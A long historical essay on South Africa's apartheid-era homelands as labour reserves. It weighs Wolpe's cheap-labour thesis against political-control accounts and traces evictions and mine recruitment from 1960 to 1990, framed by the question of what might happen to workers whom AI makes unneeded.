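# South Africa's homelands as labour reserves, and what AI might do with people whose work it no longer needs

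## What the homelands were and how they supplied labour

The homelands were ten territories that South Africa's white government assigned to the country's Black majority under apartheid, the system of racial rule that lasted from 1948 to 1994. Critics called them Bantustans. They covered about 13 per cent of the country, and much of the land was poor, crowded farmland. Most residents who earned a wage worked outside the homelands, in the mines, factories and farms of the white-controlled economy. The law allowed them to enter for work and required them to return afterwards. Their history raises the broader question of what happens to people whom a state keeps for their labour once nobody needs that labour.

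People now ask this about artificial intelligence because some of those who build it expect it to take over much of the work that humans do for pay. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that it could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, reports his warning and argues that if AI outdoes people at every present and future task, employers have little reason to hire people for the new jobs either.

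A brief web search found no published work that compares the homelands at length with a future in which AI leaves people's work unneeded. Of the nearest pieces, the University of Johannesburg's *The rise of machines and digital apartheid* is about algorithms that discriminate by race, and the Human Sciences Research Council's *Bridging innovation and inequality* is about AI, job losses and inequality in South Africa today. The comparison therefore has to begin with the history of the homelands.

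### Land, laws and chiefs

The homelands grew out of the reserves, land that the state set aside for African occupation. (Laws and histories of the period usually call Black South Africans "Africans".) Most reserves were land that African societies still held after more than a century of war with white settlers, so they were scattered. In *The Black Homelands of South Africa*, Butler, Rotberg and Adams (1978) describe how the reserve policy at first protected militarily weaker groups, but later became a cheap way to govern them and a source of "dormitories for families of migrant laborers".

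In 1913 Parliament made the reserves a national scheme through the Natives Land Act. The Act confined African landownership to about 7 per cent of the country, restricted African purchases elsewhere, and outlawed sharecropping, in which an African family farmed a white owner's land for part of the crop. Sol Plaatje, an African nationalist who documented evictions in the Free State, wrote that the African awoke on 20 June 1913 "not actually a slave, but a pariah in the land of his birth". The Act took effect slowly in other regions. *Apartheid and the Bantustans* (Evans, 2025) draws on research showing that sharecropping and African land purchase outside the reserves went on for years.

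A second land act, in 1936, promised to raise the reserves' share of the country's land to about 13 per cent, though Africans made up some 70 per cent of the population by 1970. The state bought the extra land so slowly that it had still not met the promise nearly half a century later, according to *South Africa's Black Homelands* (1983), a CIA handbook compiled largely from South African official data. Another 1936 law took the vote from the few Africans in the Cape who had it. In exchange they got an advisory body, the Natives Representative Council, whose members called it a "toy telephone" because nothing they said into it seemed to reach the government.

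The National Party won the 1948 election on the slogan of apartheid, Afrikaans for "separateness", but had no plan yet for separate African states. It first strengthened the chiefs. Under the Bantu Authorities Act of 1951, they ran the reserves as "tribal authorities", and the government paid their salaries and could appoint and dismiss them. In time they controlled much of what villagers needed, including farmland, housing plots and, through the labour bureaux, contracts to work in the mines or cities. Some chiefs sided with the government. Others defended their followers, refused orders and usually lost their posts. Villagers fought the new authorities too, most famously in Sekhukhuneland in 1958 and Pondoland in 1960, where they also resisted government schemes to cull their cattle and fence off common land. South African History Online, a public history project, describes migrant workers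 collecting funds and appointing lawyers for these rural struggles.

The Promotion of Bantu Self-Government Act of 1959 turned the reserves into homelands. It divided Africans into eight "national units", each of which was to have its own government, and abolished the little African representation left in the national Parliament. The number of units later rose to ten. Transkei, the largest single block of land, got a legislative assembly dominated by unelected chiefs in 1963.

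The citizenship act of 1970 then assigned every Black South African to a homeland, including city people who had no link with one. According to figures that Butler and colleagues reproduce, only about 42 per cent of Africans lived in the homeland of their own group in the early 1970s. Only 1.6 per cent of the Southern Sotho lived in theirs, Qwaqwa, because it was tiny. Evans writes that the act stripped Black South Africans of their legal domicile in the Republic, but the CIA handbook says that they held homeland citizenship in addition to South African citizenship, and lost their South African citizenship only when "their" homeland became independent.

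Four homelands took "independence": Transkei in 1976, Bophuthatswana in 1977, Venda in 1979 and Ciskei in 1981. No country outside South Africa recognised them. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which later investigated the abuses of the period, estimated that by 1981 about eight million Africans had become foreigners in the country of their birth. All ten homelands rejoined South Africa in 1994, the year of the first democratic election. According to the Mail & Guardian, the new government had to merge 151 departments and about 650,000 homeland officials into its own administration.

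### One worker's route

Under the migrant labour system, workers spent contract periods in mines, on farms and in towns while their families had to stay in the reserves. Pass laws and labour bureaux, together known as influx control, determined which Africans could live and work in towns.

A young man in a Transkei village in the 1970s needed cash because the reserves had long since stopped producing enough food for the people in them, but he had little hope of finding paid work nearby. The CIA estimated that the homelands together gained about 2,500 new jobs and 100,000 new jobseekers a year. He could sign on with a recruiter for the gold mines, or go to his district's labour bureau and wait for a requisition, an employer's order for a certain number of workers.

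Requisitions were scarce, and officials rationed them. A labour officer in Transkei said in 1981 that when requisitions ran short, his office passed over the districts where the mines recruited heavily, so that every district had a fair chance. Within a district, the chief's influence over contracts gave him power over any family whose son needed one.

Officially, the labour bureaux matched workers to jobs. Greenberg, in *State against the market in South Africa*, quotes the secretary of the responsible department promising an "equitable distribution of all the labour available", and official training texts that described rural and urban controls as fitting neatly together. Hindson, in *The Role of the Labour Bureaux in South Africa*, found that each bureau also had to keep Africans out of the towns or expel them. Rival sections of the same office handled placement and expulsion, and expulsion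 almost always took priority. Officials could therefore be sending workers away from a city that was short of them.

Once he had a contract, the man could travel. He had to carry a reference book, an identity document that people called the *dompas*, or "stupid" pass, showing that he had permission to be where he was. Without permission he could stay in a town for no more than 72 hours, unless he was one of the minority with residence rights there. Between 1967 and 1979 the authorities investigated or tried about 5.5 million people under these rules. According to the CIA, they forcibly removed most of them to a homeland, but many soon returned to the city. The controls therefore never worked as completely as the laws implied.

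The contract tied the worker to one employer. If he lost the job, he lost his reason for being in town, and to take a better job in another white area he had to get past the bureaux again, so he had strong reasons to stay. The mines had their own ways of bringing back the men they wanted. In the 1960s the Anglo American group began issuing "bonus cards" to stabilise its workforce, and other companies followed. By the early 1980s the Chamber of Mines, the owners' association, could look up a miner's skill, experience and work record on a central computer.

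In principle, a migrant worker who worked continuously for one employer for ten years earned the right to live in town permanently. The government did not count years worked on successive contracts. In May 1983 the courts ruled that those years did count, which would have let about 143,000 of some 800,000 migrant workers stay immediately and bring their families. In August Parliament amended the pass laws and undid most of the ruling.

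Migrant workers lived in compounds or hostels. The closed compound began on the Kimberley diamond fields around 1885, where companies wanted to stop men smuggling out stones and made it very hard for them to leave before their contracts expired. Gold-mining companies copied the system. Later hostels confined men less, but they were cramped and meant for men only. At Lwandle, near Cape Town, which opened in 1958 to house workers for the fruit and canning industry, four to six men shared a small room and a whole block shared rudimentary toilets and washrooms. Women lived there anyway, some of them domestic servants from the next town who joined their husbands at weekends, and the police regularly harassed and arrested them.

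Part of the migrant worker's wage went home. Many homeland households could not have survived without these remittances, and the CIA put their average income, even with remittances included, at barely $300 a head a year. When his contract ended, the worker had to go home, and to get another he went back to the recruiter or the bureau. An African witness described this cycle to a government commission as early as 1930–32, in testimony that Hindson quotes at the start of his paper. He said white employers treated Africans as "just so many horses that have to be stabled" until the hours when they wanted labour again.

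About half of the homelands' wage earners were migrants like this man, according to CIA figures. Another 30 per cent commuted daily, and a fifth worked inside the homelands. Commuters lived in settlements within a bus ride of a city, though the ride could take many hours of the day. Many younger women, shut out of the better-paid contracts, went to town without papers and took what work they could find. The gold mines recruited heavily in Mozambique and Malawi as well as in the homelands.

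### Who stayed behind, and who paid

Most homeland residents were women, children and old people. Some had always lived there, and others came after the state removed them from towns and white-owned farms. Women kept these households going without pay. They raised the children, cared for the old and nursed the sick, including men made ill by mining, and they farmed what land they could get, often through a husband or another male relative. In the 1950s the state began making women carry passes too, so a mother who wanted a job in the city faced legal restrictions as well as the need to care for her children.

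An employer who hired a man from the reserves had paid nothing towards his upbringing and could leave the relatives who raised him to support him in old age. The sociologist Harold Wolpe later made this unpaid support central to his explanation of low wages.

Women did this care work in hard conditions. South African scholars estimated that half of Ciskei's children were malnourished, and the CIA handbook puts Black infant mortality at 25 per cent in the homelands, against 10 per cent in the country as a whole. These figures are rough because, according to the handbook, Pretoria collected almost no statistics on social conditions and stopped collecting data altogether once a homeland became "independent". In Lebowa in the 1940s and 1950s, women resisted by cutting the fences of state-held farms and ploughing the land, often with the support of local chiefs. Later they ran self-help groups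 and church associations that helped families through bad months.

The homelands could not afford their own schools, clinics and salaries, and in the early 1980s the government in Pretoria covered about two-thirds of most homeland budgets. The main reason was that people slept, grew up and grew old in the homelands but earned their wages and paid much of their tax in white South Africa. There was little local business to tax, and outsiders owned most of the firms that did open and took the profits away. According to *An Economic History of the Homelands*, an essay on Substack, the land was in 78 fragments and the average distance to the nearest large city was 186 kilometres in a straight line. In 1955 a government commission recommended heavy investment in the reserves, but Hendrik Verwoerd, then the minister in charge and later prime minister, refused to pay for industry there on anything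 like the scale recommended. The act of 1959 nevertheless moved some of the cost of welfare and unemployment onto the homeland administrations.

Pretoria also had a political reason to keep paying, since its money paid the chiefs, clerks and police who ran the homelands. Independence did not end this dependence. Transkei issued its own passports and sold visas for 25 cents, but well over half of its annual budget came from Pretoria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘If You Won One, Would You Keep It?’*. Bophuthatswana, which had platinum and a casino resort, was the exception, with South African aid making up 27 per cent of its budget in 1991–92, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

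Homeland leaders disliked hearing these transfers described as Pretoria's generosity. They argued that the payments only matched the taxes that authorised migrants from the homelands were already paying in the white cities. The CIA's analysts, who were critical of most of these leaders, agreed.

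## Why the homelands existed: cheap labour or political control

Historians have argued for fifty years about why white governments kept the homelands, though they agree on much of what the homelands did to people. Some argue that the state kept the reserves going to keep labour cheap, because a worker whose family lived on reserve land cost his employer less than one whose family lived in town. Others argue that a white minority wanted to go on ruling a Black majority, and that its leaders, who disagreed about how to do it, arrived at the homelands by improvising repeatedly.

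### Wolpe's argument

Harold Wolpe set out the cheap-labour thesis in a 1972 article. He was an opposition activist who had escaped imprisonment in South Africa and become an academic in Britain. Beinart and Dubow (1995) reprint a shortened version of the article in *Segregation and Apartheid in Twentieth-Century South Africa* and say that no other single work became so central to the radical analysis of segregation. Most writers at the time explained apartheid by the National Party's ideology. They argued that the party was more racist than the governments before it and pursued its racial aims even when they damaged the economy. Wolpe thought these writers had overlooked how much employers gained from apartheid.

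He took his account of wages from Marx, and White (2025), in *Articulations of kinship and capital in Southern African anthropology*, explains how it works. Employers as a class have to pay enough to bring workers back to work, both the next day and in the next generation. That covers the worker's own food, clothing and housing, and also the cost of raising the children who will one day replace him. Whatever value he adds beyond his wage goes to the employer. Where workers own no land, the wage has to cover all of this upkeep. For a migrant worker, the employer could leave out whatever the family in the reserve supplied in food and care. Wolpe wrote no equation, but his argument comes down to this one:

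wage = upkeep − reserve product

Upkeep is what a family needs to maintain its customary standard of living. The reserve product is the part of that upkeep the family produces by working reserve land. The wage is the least employers can pay and still have a workforce in twenty years.

Suppose a family needs £10 a month and supplies £4 of it from its own fields and labour. A mine can then pay the father £6. If his work adds £12 a month to the value of what the mine produces, the mine keeps the other £6. Now suppose that crowding and soil erosion cut the family's own product to £1. The mine would have to pay £9 to maintain the family's standard of living, which would leave the mine £3. If it still pays £6, the family must live on £7. Either the mine or the family loses £3 a month, depending on whether the worker can strike, change jobs or bring his family to town.

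Much of Wolpe's article is about the conditions under which the subsidy could last. The worker's family needed land, and he and his relatives had to keep honouring their obligations to each other, or he would get no share of what they grew. The reserves also had to produce enough for families to survive on a low wage, but not so much that men could stay at home.

Wolpe interpreted several laws this way. The Natives Land Act of 1913 restricted African land purchases, but it also stopped white people from buying land inside the reserves. He argued that without this ban, white buyers would have kept buying African land, leaving more and more migrant workers' families without fields. A rule of one plot for each man, which dated from a Cape law of 1894, kept richer Africans from buying out their neighbours. The state also backed chiefs and customary law, which helped preserve the family obligations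 the arrangement relied on.

Wolpe's most direct evidence came from the employers. In 1944 the Chamber of Mines told a government wage commission that the mines gained when workers went home after each contract, because the mines could then get "unskilled labour at a rate less than ordinarily paid in industry". Without this system, the Chamber said, the worker would lose his "subsidiary means of subsistence" and tend to settle permanently on the Witwatersrand, the gold-mining region around Johannesburg, "with increased requirements". The largest employer of migrant workers was very nearly stating Wolpe's equation. This is good evidence that mine owners understood the subsidy and wanted to keep it, but much weaker evidence about why Parliament had passed the land act 31 years earlier.

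### From farming to force

The second step of the argument begins with the failure of reserve farming. By the 1920s the reserves had little left to sell. An official estimated that in the years before 1929 a Transkei family of five earned about £4 a year from the produce left after it had fed itself. A commission of 1930–32 warned that erosion might ruin the land permanently. By 1948 another commission had found that nearly a third of families in the Ciskei reserve had no land to plough, and that in one district 29 per cent of married men owned no cattle.

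At the same time, more workers were settling in the towns. About 13 per cent of Africans lived in urban areas in 1911 and 24 per cent in 1946. Many of the newcomers worked in factories, which, unlike the mines, did not send workers home at the end of a contract. A worker who had brought his family to town and lost touch with his relatives in the reserve received nothing from their fields, even when the harvest was good.

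The reserve product in the equation was shrinking, so either wages had to rise or families had to live on less. Workers fought for higher wages. Employers lost nearly ten times as many hours to African strikes in the 1940s as in the 1930s, and African mineworkers held a huge strike in 1946. Thousands of people also joined bus boycotts and squatters' movements.

White South Africans disagreed about what to do. According to Wolpe, large English-owned companies were ready for limited reforms, and the United Party, then in government, campaigned on a version of them in the 1948 election. But employers could raise African pay without losing profit only if someone else bore the cost. That would most likely be white workers, because employers could give their better-paid jobs to Africans at less than the white wage. White workers therefore had reason to prefer repression. So did Afrikaner businessmen,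 who were struggling to compete with bigger English-owned companies and wanted cheap labour.

Wolpe saw apartheid as the state's way of keeping African labour cheap by force once farming in the reserves no longer did so. A 1953 law made it illegal for Africans to strike, and the government refused to recognise their trade unions. Influx control served the same purpose, since officials could use it against workers who caused trouble.

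The homelands acquired a new economic use as places where a very low standard of living could be treated as normal. From 1960 the government encouraged companies to build factories just outside them. By 1968 investors had put about £160 million into these border areas, and the factories employed around 100,000 Africans. Neither the wage rules of other regions nor the rules reserving skilled jobs for white workers applied there, so a company could hire Africans for skilled work and pay them far less than in Johannesburg. It also avoided much of the cost of city life, since officials and employers assumed that a family in a homeland needed less. In the invented example, the state would now be pushing down the £10 itself.

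### How well the evidence fits

The economist Francis Wilson, in his history of labour on the gold mines from 1911 to 1969, found that Black miners' cash wages bought no more at the end of the period than at the beginning. If reserve farming was failing, then wages did not make up the loss and families absorbed it, as Wolpe claimed.

However, flat wages could have had other causes. The Chamber of Mines recruited nearly all African miners through its own organisations, so the mines did not have to bid against one another. By Wolpe's own account, up to half of the African miners between 1910 and 1940 came from outside South Africa. Evans notes that from the interwar years the mines relied more on foreign workers to avoid competing for labour at home. An employer with that much market power can hold wages down whether or not the workers' families have land to farm.

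Land can also strengthen a worker's bargaining position, because a family that can feed itself can refuse a bad offer. When the mines opened in the later nineteenth century, many African farmers took the chance to grow crops for the market. White, drawing on the historian Colin Bundy, describes how deliberate policy took that livelihood away from their twentieth-century successors. The reserves made labour cheap only after land shortage and the need for cash had left people unable to stay at home. Force was therefore part of the system from the beginning, so Wolpe seems to divide the history too neatly into an earlier period, when farming kept labour cheap, and a later one, when the police did.

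Wolpe's dates are also open to question. In *Agricultural production in the African reserves of South Africa, 1918-1969*, Simkins observed that scholars who disagreed about many aspects of South African society agreed that reserve farming had declined. He tested this consensus, including Wolpe's version, against production figures starting with the first national farm census in 1918. As other historians usually summarise his results, the reserves were already well short of feeding their people at the start, output per head then held fairly steady until about the mid-1950s, and it fell steeply only after that.

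If that is right, the collapse came too late to explain the election of 1948 or the first apartheid laws. Apartheid may have helped cause the collapse, since the state was by then moving large numbers of people onto land that was already full. A defender of Wolpe could answer that a slow decline was enough when so many workers were also cutting their ties with the reserves. That is possible, but Wolpe had little evidence for it. He acknowledged that there was "virtually no data" on how many migrant workers had families producing food, and he inferred the answer from the general situation.

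The averages also hide large differences between households. A government inquiry of the 1950s found that about 13 per cent of families in the reserves received 46 per cent of the income earned there. In the invented example, suppose four families produce £7, £5, £4 and nothing. Their average is still £4, and the mine still pays each man £6, but the family without land has only £6 to live on when it needs £10. That family's wage is low because it lacks alternatives, not because the reserve subsidises the mine.

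Anthropologists who worked in rural households in the 1970s found evidence that was harder to reconcile with Wolpe's argument. Colin Murray studied villages in Lesotho, an independent country from which many men went to work in South African mines, and Andrew Spiegel worked both there and in Transkei. In White's account of their research, the households that did best at farming were by no means the ones that depended least on wages, because money from the mines paid for farming.

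They explained the differences partly by a household's age. A newly married couple lived almost entirely on the husband's wage. Over the years he put some of his earnings into livestock and into the relationships through which a family got fields, and the household came to live more from farming. When he stopped migrating and his children left to start their own homes, the farm declined for lack of money. Older people then needed a share of younger men's wages, and one way to get it was bridewealth, the payments a husband makes to his wife's family. Murray thought this was why bridewealth in Lesotho stayed so high. A household that looked rich and one that looked poor might be at different points in the same cycle.

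So in these villages wages were supporting reserve farming, the reverse of what Wolpe had described. White does not think this refutes Wolpe, who had argued that the farming subsidy was already running out by the 1940s, thirty years before the anthropologists arrived. White keeps the core of the thesis, that employers depend on unpaid household work, but drops the idea that South Africa was exceptional in this, because women everywhere raise and care for workers without pay. In his view the South African state has kept households producing workers whom employers need not fully pay for, in one way after another: reserve farming, then homeland rule, then factories near the homelands and, arguably, today's cash grants.

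This version of the thesis avoids the problem of farm output, because a grandmother goes on caring for children after the maize has failed. But it explains less, because if households also subsidise employers in countries that never had pass laws or homelands, the subsidy cannot be why South Africa had them.

### The Tomlinson Commission

The government turned down a chance to rebuild reserve farming. In 1950, a commission under F. R. Tomlinson began studying whether the reserves could support a separate African society. In 1955, it recommended spending £104 million on them over ten years. It wanted to abolish the rule of one plot for each man, so that some families could make a full living from the land while others gave up farming and took jobs. It also wanted white-owned companies to invest inside the reserves and along their borders. The commission estimated that even if the government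 did all this, there would still be as many Africans as white people in the "white" areas at the end of the century.

Verwoerd thought this too expensive. A more limited five-year plan that began in 1961 provided for £57 million, with two-thirds for building towns and only £7.3 million for soil conservation. The government also refused to let white companies invest inside the reserves, and changed its mind only years later.

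Wolpe suggested two probable reasons for the refusal besides cost. Larger farms would have left more people landless, and they would have gone to the cities. A class of prosperous African farmers might also have competed with white farmers and, in time, challenged white rule. A government that was mainly trying to restore the farming subsidy would probably have spent more on farming. The refusal is therefore evidence against the first half of Wolpe's argument as an explanation of apartheid. It is compatible with the second half, in which force had replaced farming, but also with the view that the government wanted political separation at low cost.

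### The case for political control

Those who emphasise political control can point to the land act of 1913, which fixed the reserves' boundaries. If the reserves existed to supply the mines with labour, mine owners should have lobbied for it. According to Evans, the historian Harvey Feinberg found no evidence that they did, but found that farmers from the Orange Free State had influenced the act. These farmers disliked competition from African farmers and wanted Africans on white-owned land to be servants rather than independent tenants. Evans also cites William Beinart and Peter Delius, who call the act "a holding operation and a statement of intent", which fits its slow effect outside the Free State.

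Wolpe himself described the act's effect on migrant labour as "possibly unintended", and an industry can profit from a law it never asked for. But in that case the profit does not explain why Parliament passed the law. It can at most help explain why the law lasted, once employers had come to rely on it and could defend it before commissions, as the Chamber did in 1944.

White politicians began to worry about a united African working class in the 1920s, well before apartheid, as the Industrial and Commercial Workers' Union organised Africans on farms and in the reserves as well as in the towns. Evans connects this fear with a 1927 law meant to restore the authority of chiefs, under the government's ultimate control, as a conservative counterweight. In Wolpe's article, chiefs mattered mainly because they helped hold together the families that subsidised wages, at least in the earlier period.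 On Evans's reading, officials valued chiefs because a villager who answered to one was less likely to join a national movement.

Posel (1988), in *The Construction of Apartheid, 1948-1961*, makes the fullest case that apartheid did not follow a master plan. The National Party won the 1948 election with 39.4 per cent of the vote, and its supporters disagreed about what apartheid meant, mainly over African labour. Between 1935 and 1945 the number of Africans in manufacturing had more than doubled, to about 245,000, and they now made up over half of the industrial workforce.

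Posel calls one camp the purists. They came mostly from the Afrikaner lower middle class and working class, and had strong support in the Dutch Reformed Church. They believed that if white people kept depending on African workers, they would eventually lose power to them, because the workers' numbers, education and bargaining strength would keep growing and force could not hold them back forever. The purists were therefore prepared to give up cheap labour, and wanted the state to limit African employment, promote machinery and white immigration, and gradually move Africans to the reserves.

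Their opponents, whom Posel calls practical, included most Afrikaner farmers, manufacturers and traders. They thought that a tougher state could deal with unrest and that the economy would need African workers for another fifty or a hundred years, and perhaps always. The main Afrikaner business association told the Tomlinson Commission that it preferred settled workers to migrant ones, and the farmers' union agreed that genuine jobseekers should be able to settle in town with their families. This is hard to reconcile with Wolpe's claim that Afrikaner business embraced apartheid to preserve cheap migrant labour. The party's 1947 policy report, which many scholars have treated as the blueprint for apartheid, contained parts of both positions and left the disagreement unresolved.

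In the 1950s, policy was closer to the practical side. White farmers had voted heavily for the party, and their union had a standing committee that met the minister of Native Affairs or his most senior official to discuss labour, wages and policy. The farmers wanted the state to steer workers away from the cities and towards the farms. The department let industry go on hiring Africans, accepted that some city families had a right to stay, and tried without success to stop any more from settling. Pressure from African organisations, business groups and members of Parliament forced Verwoerd to widen the right of residence, and employers kept bringing in rural workers even when people in town were unemployed. The urban African population grew by 48 per cent between 1951 and 1960. In 1961 a conference of the department's own chief commissioners called the labour bureaux "a complete failure".

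The idea of independent homelands also came late. In 1951 opponents in the Senate accused Verwoerd of planning a set of African states. He flatly denied it, asking "How could small scattered states arise?" and saying that his party had no intention of cutting pieces out of South Africa to make them. In 1959, as prime minister, he told Parliament that the African areas could develop into full independence if their people proved capable of it. B. J. Vorster, who succeeded him in 1966, was more definite in 1968, saying "We shall lead them to independence."

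The main changes in between came from outside South Africa. African colonies were winning independence, and criticism at the United Nations was growing. Evans argues that the immediate trigger was Britain's announcement of self-government for its three neighbouring territories, now Lesotho, Botswana and Eswatini. The South African government responded by hurrying the self-government act of 1959 through Parliament. It hoped that if tiny Lesotho could become a country, the world might accept Transkei as one, and white South Africa could say that its African population had the vote somewhere else. This hope was less absurd than it now appears, since British and American leaders declined for many years to rule out recognition.

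Verwoerd admitted in 1961 that the new policy "is not what we wanted to see". Posel quotes a blunter statement from the period that the policy's purpose was "buying the white man his freedom and the right to retain domination". Ministers who had talked of inferior races also began to talk of separate nations with their own cultures.

Africans also shaped these improvisations. Officials first considered building the model homeland around the Zulu kingdom, but rival claims to its leadership made that difficult, so they turned to Transkei. Most chiefs there had been unenthusiastic about the government's plans, but in 1955 those on Transkei's advisory council agreed to them after Verwoerd and his officials promised money and greater autonomy. Pixley ka Isaka Seme, an African lawyer and politician, had urged the department to revive chiefly rule, hoping it would protect African interests and restrain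 the young, but the chiefs became officials who answered to Pretoria. Meanwhile, protest in the towns and the rural revolts of 1958 and 1960 repeatedly showed the government how little control it had.

### When employers and the government wanted different things

Events after March 1960 are the clearest test of the two accounts, because for once the government and most large employers wanted opposite things. That month, police at Sharpeville, south of Johannesburg, fired on people protesting against the pass laws and killed 69 of them. Unrest spread, the government declared a state of emergency, and R180 million in capital left the country within the year.

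The main business associations, including the Chamber of Mines, urged the government to relax its controls on Africans who had settled in the cities, hoping to win the loyalty of a Black middle class. Industry needed African workers more than ever by this time. If the government had set policy to suit large employers, we would expect it to have relaxed these controls.

Instead, officials began to argue that no African really belonged in a city, not even those born there, and from 1961 they removed people they considered "unproductive". The department also tried to limit how many Africans a business could employ for each white worker. Employers and city councils protested and blocked two such bills, in 1960 and 1963, but in 1967 Parliament gave the government power to cap African employment in particular areas and types of work. The minister responsible, Daan de Wet Nel, had warned in 1964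 that if apartheid failed, "it would probably be due to uncontrolled economic integration", much as the purists had warned twenty years earlier.

Posel attributes the change to who held power. Three men from the South African Bureau of Racial Affairs, an Afrikaner research body that had once campaigned for total segregation, now held the top posts in the department. Verwoerd had given more influence to the Broederbond, a secret society of Afrikaner professionals and officials. The farmers' union had become more anxious about the growing urban workforce. The party had won 53 per cent of the vote in 1961, so it could risk offending businessmen.

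A follower of Wolpe could reply that governments sometimes protect an economic system against the short-sighted wishes of individual companies, so a state that feared revolution might have been defending long-run profits. But by that reasoning, almost any policy could count as a defence of profits, including one that employers opposed for years.

The farmers are a better argument for Wolpe's side. They were employers too, and they wanted influx control largely because it stopped their workers from leaving for better pay in town. Posel and Evans both give them great weight. Both historians keep labour in the explanation, but they put white farmers, who could also vote the government out, at its centre instead of mine owners. They also add a fear of the African majority that could outweigh what employers wanted, and the evidence from 1959 onwards seems to make that addition necessary. Wolpe's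 thesis explains well what the gold mines gained from the reserves and why they defended them, but not why a government would turn the reserves into imitation countries or ration labour to South Africa's own factories.

### If nobody needs the workers

The accounts imply different outcomes once employers stop hiring. In the invented example, a mine that no longer needs the father's work pays him no wage, so it saves nothing when his family grows £4 worth of food. Employers then have no reason to care whether the family has land or a chief, or lives in the country or in town. On Wolpe's view, the economic reason for preserving the reserves would disappear, and taxpayers who supported them would get nothing in return.

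This would not happen with the first rise in unemployment. People without jobs can still be useful to employers as a reserve army of labour, because employers can hire them when business improves and their presence discourages other workers from asking for higher pay. The reason disappears only when they become a surplus population, whom employers do not expect to need again. Even then, Wolpe's argument leaves open whether the state would let them move to the cities, support them where they were, or abandon them.

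If the aim was political control, confinement should continue and might become stricter when employers no longer need the workers. People without work still outnumber the white minority and can demand the vote, land and a share of the country's wealth. The government had let Africans into the towns because employers needed them, and without that need it could keep them out at less cost to the economy. The purists of the 1940s had planned for this when they proposed to bring in machines first and move the workers afterwards.

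The distinction between cheap labour and political control also matters for any comparison with AI. If the owners of AI systems wanted only people's labour, they would have no reason to keep controlling those people once robots could do the work. If the owners, or the governments protecting them, also feared what a majority might vote for or take, robots would remove one of the main reasons for letting those people in.

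## What happened when fewer workers were wanted, 1960 to 1990

White South Africa never stopped employing Black workers, so neither account of the homelands has been fully tested. A partial test is possible because, between 1960 and 1990, farmers, mine owners and manufacturers each stopped wanting some of the workers they had relied on, and the government moved millions of people into the homelands.

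These losses began in the 1960s, while the economy was growing quickly and total African employment was rising. According to Tomlinson and Hyslop's *Industrial Decentralisation, Bantustan Policy, and the Control of Labour in South Africa* (1984), the Black population of the big cities rose from 2.1 million in 1960 to 2.7 million in 1970, even though officials were expelling people from those cities throughout the decade. Demand for Black labour fell in some places and for some people while it rose elsewhere.

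### Tractors and tenants

South Africa had 291 tractors in 1918, 87,451 in 1955 and about 210,000 in 1970, according to Hemson, in *Removals*. Many of the Black families on white-owned farms were labour tenants, who worked for the owner for part of the year and in return could live there, plough a few fields and graze cattle. The arrangement suited an owner who had more land than he could cultivate and needed many workers at harvest. Once he had a tractor, he needed fewer people to plough and could use the tenants' fields himself. Steeply rising land prices also made those fields worth more to him.

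In July 1970 the government banned new labour-tenant contracts in 36 areas, including large farming districts in the Transvaal and Natal. In the Natal district of Weenen, one farmer got a court order against his tenants, and in November 1971 tractors dragging a steel cable pulled down 21 huts and left about 200 people homeless. Other Weenen families ended up in the crowded Msinga reserve, where they had no fields or gardens. The people already living there were also poor, and they objected when the newcomers, who had no cattle, burned cow dung for fuel. By May 1972 a newspaper was reporting that children there were starving.

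Hemson retells another newspaper's story about a tenant it called "William". A new owner had bought the farm where William lived and given its seventeen families three months to leave. William spent ten months on the road looking for a place. The local commissioner told him that the old farm system had ended, and officials suggested an area that, William said, had no houses, pasture or water. "We are not being difficult, but we want somewhere to live," he told the reporter.

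Machinery was one of several reasons for the evictions. Evans connects them with pressure from organised white farmers, who objected to African tenants on white-owned land, and with the state's drive to remove people it called squatters. Farming still needed labour. In 1960 it employed 35 per cent of South Africa's adult men while producing 11 per cent of national output. In Israel, where farming had about the same share of output, it employed 14 per cent. Hemson concluded that the state was keeping surplus workers on the farms to hold down wages. But the figures would look much the same if farmers had been slow to replace workers who cost them so little with machines.

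The state tried to stop farm workers from leaving for the towns. Officials in Pretoria kept a central register of farm labourers, and in 1968 a deputy minister assured farmers that no city employer could legally hire anyone on it. So farmers were expelling some families while the law kept others from leaving.

The two policies fit together if farmers wanted a small permanent staff and many people they could call on at harvest. Lacey describes this change in *Feudalism in the age of computers*. Farmers had once kept as many families as possible on their land to have enough workers in the busy months. After the removals, they kept a core of skilled workers and fetched everyone else from the homelands for a few months a year. Lacey interviewed a man whom the state had moved to Sada, a resettlement township in Ciskei, more than ten years earlier. He and his neighbours had had to sell their cattle.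 His reference book was still marked "farm labour only". He said that when the season was over, "we must just starve for the six months after they throw us back here."

Farmers still wanted male workers for half the year, but they no longer had to house them for the other half or let their families use the land. The owner of a tomato farm near the Lebowa homeland hired women and children instead of men, and paid them in tomatoes, which they then had to sell.

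### Mines and factories

In the gold mines, by contrast, demand for South African workers rose, at least at first. In 1973 just over 80 per cent of the miners came from outside South Africa. The next year an air crash killed Malawian miners on their way home, and Malawi's president, Hastings Banda, withdrew about 100,000 of his citizens from the mines. In 1975 Mozambique became independent under a Marxist government. Mine owners could no longer rely on either country for labour, and by 1979 foreigners made up barely 40 per cent of the workforce.

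The homelands were full of people without jobs, but few of them wanted to work in the mines. Only 4,000 South African novices came forward in 1974 to replace the 100,000 Malawians, although the mines had raised wages substantially and a recession was putting people out of work. Lacey describes how officials then limited the alternatives. They could treat citizens of the "independent" homelands as foreigners and exclude them from other kinds of work, and they kept other employers' requests for workers out of the districts where the mines recruited. By 1981 a recruiter in Transkei, whose agency kept its gates locked against the crowds outside, said he was building up "our local reservoir of workers", who now accepted longer contracts and shorter rests between them.

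Malawian villages suddenly lost a large amount of work, as recruitment of Malawians for all South African employers fell from about 232,000 in 1974 to 31,000 in 1981. The South African government had no homeland to fund in Malawi, so the families who lost those wages cost it nothing. Homeland villages came to depend on the new mining jobs in South Africa, but those jobs did not last either. Employment on the gold mines peaked at around half a million in the later 1980s and then began a long decline.

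In manufacturing, machines and the law both reduced openings for unskilled people. Large companies, especially the multinationals with the most machinery, wanted skilled workers who would stay. When recession came in 1982, the steelmaker Iscor planned to shed 10,000 workers. Many employers also let contracts run out, so migrant workers could lose their jobs without being dismissed.

Even before the recession, during the short boom of 1981, recruitment in the homelands had dropped by more than 850,000 registrations in five years. Some of that drop may reflect longer contracts rather than fewer workers, since workers registered again for each new contract. But the drop fits what people told Lacey at the labour offices. "Not even the mines want us now", said a jobseeker in the Herschel district, who had been hoping for farm work.

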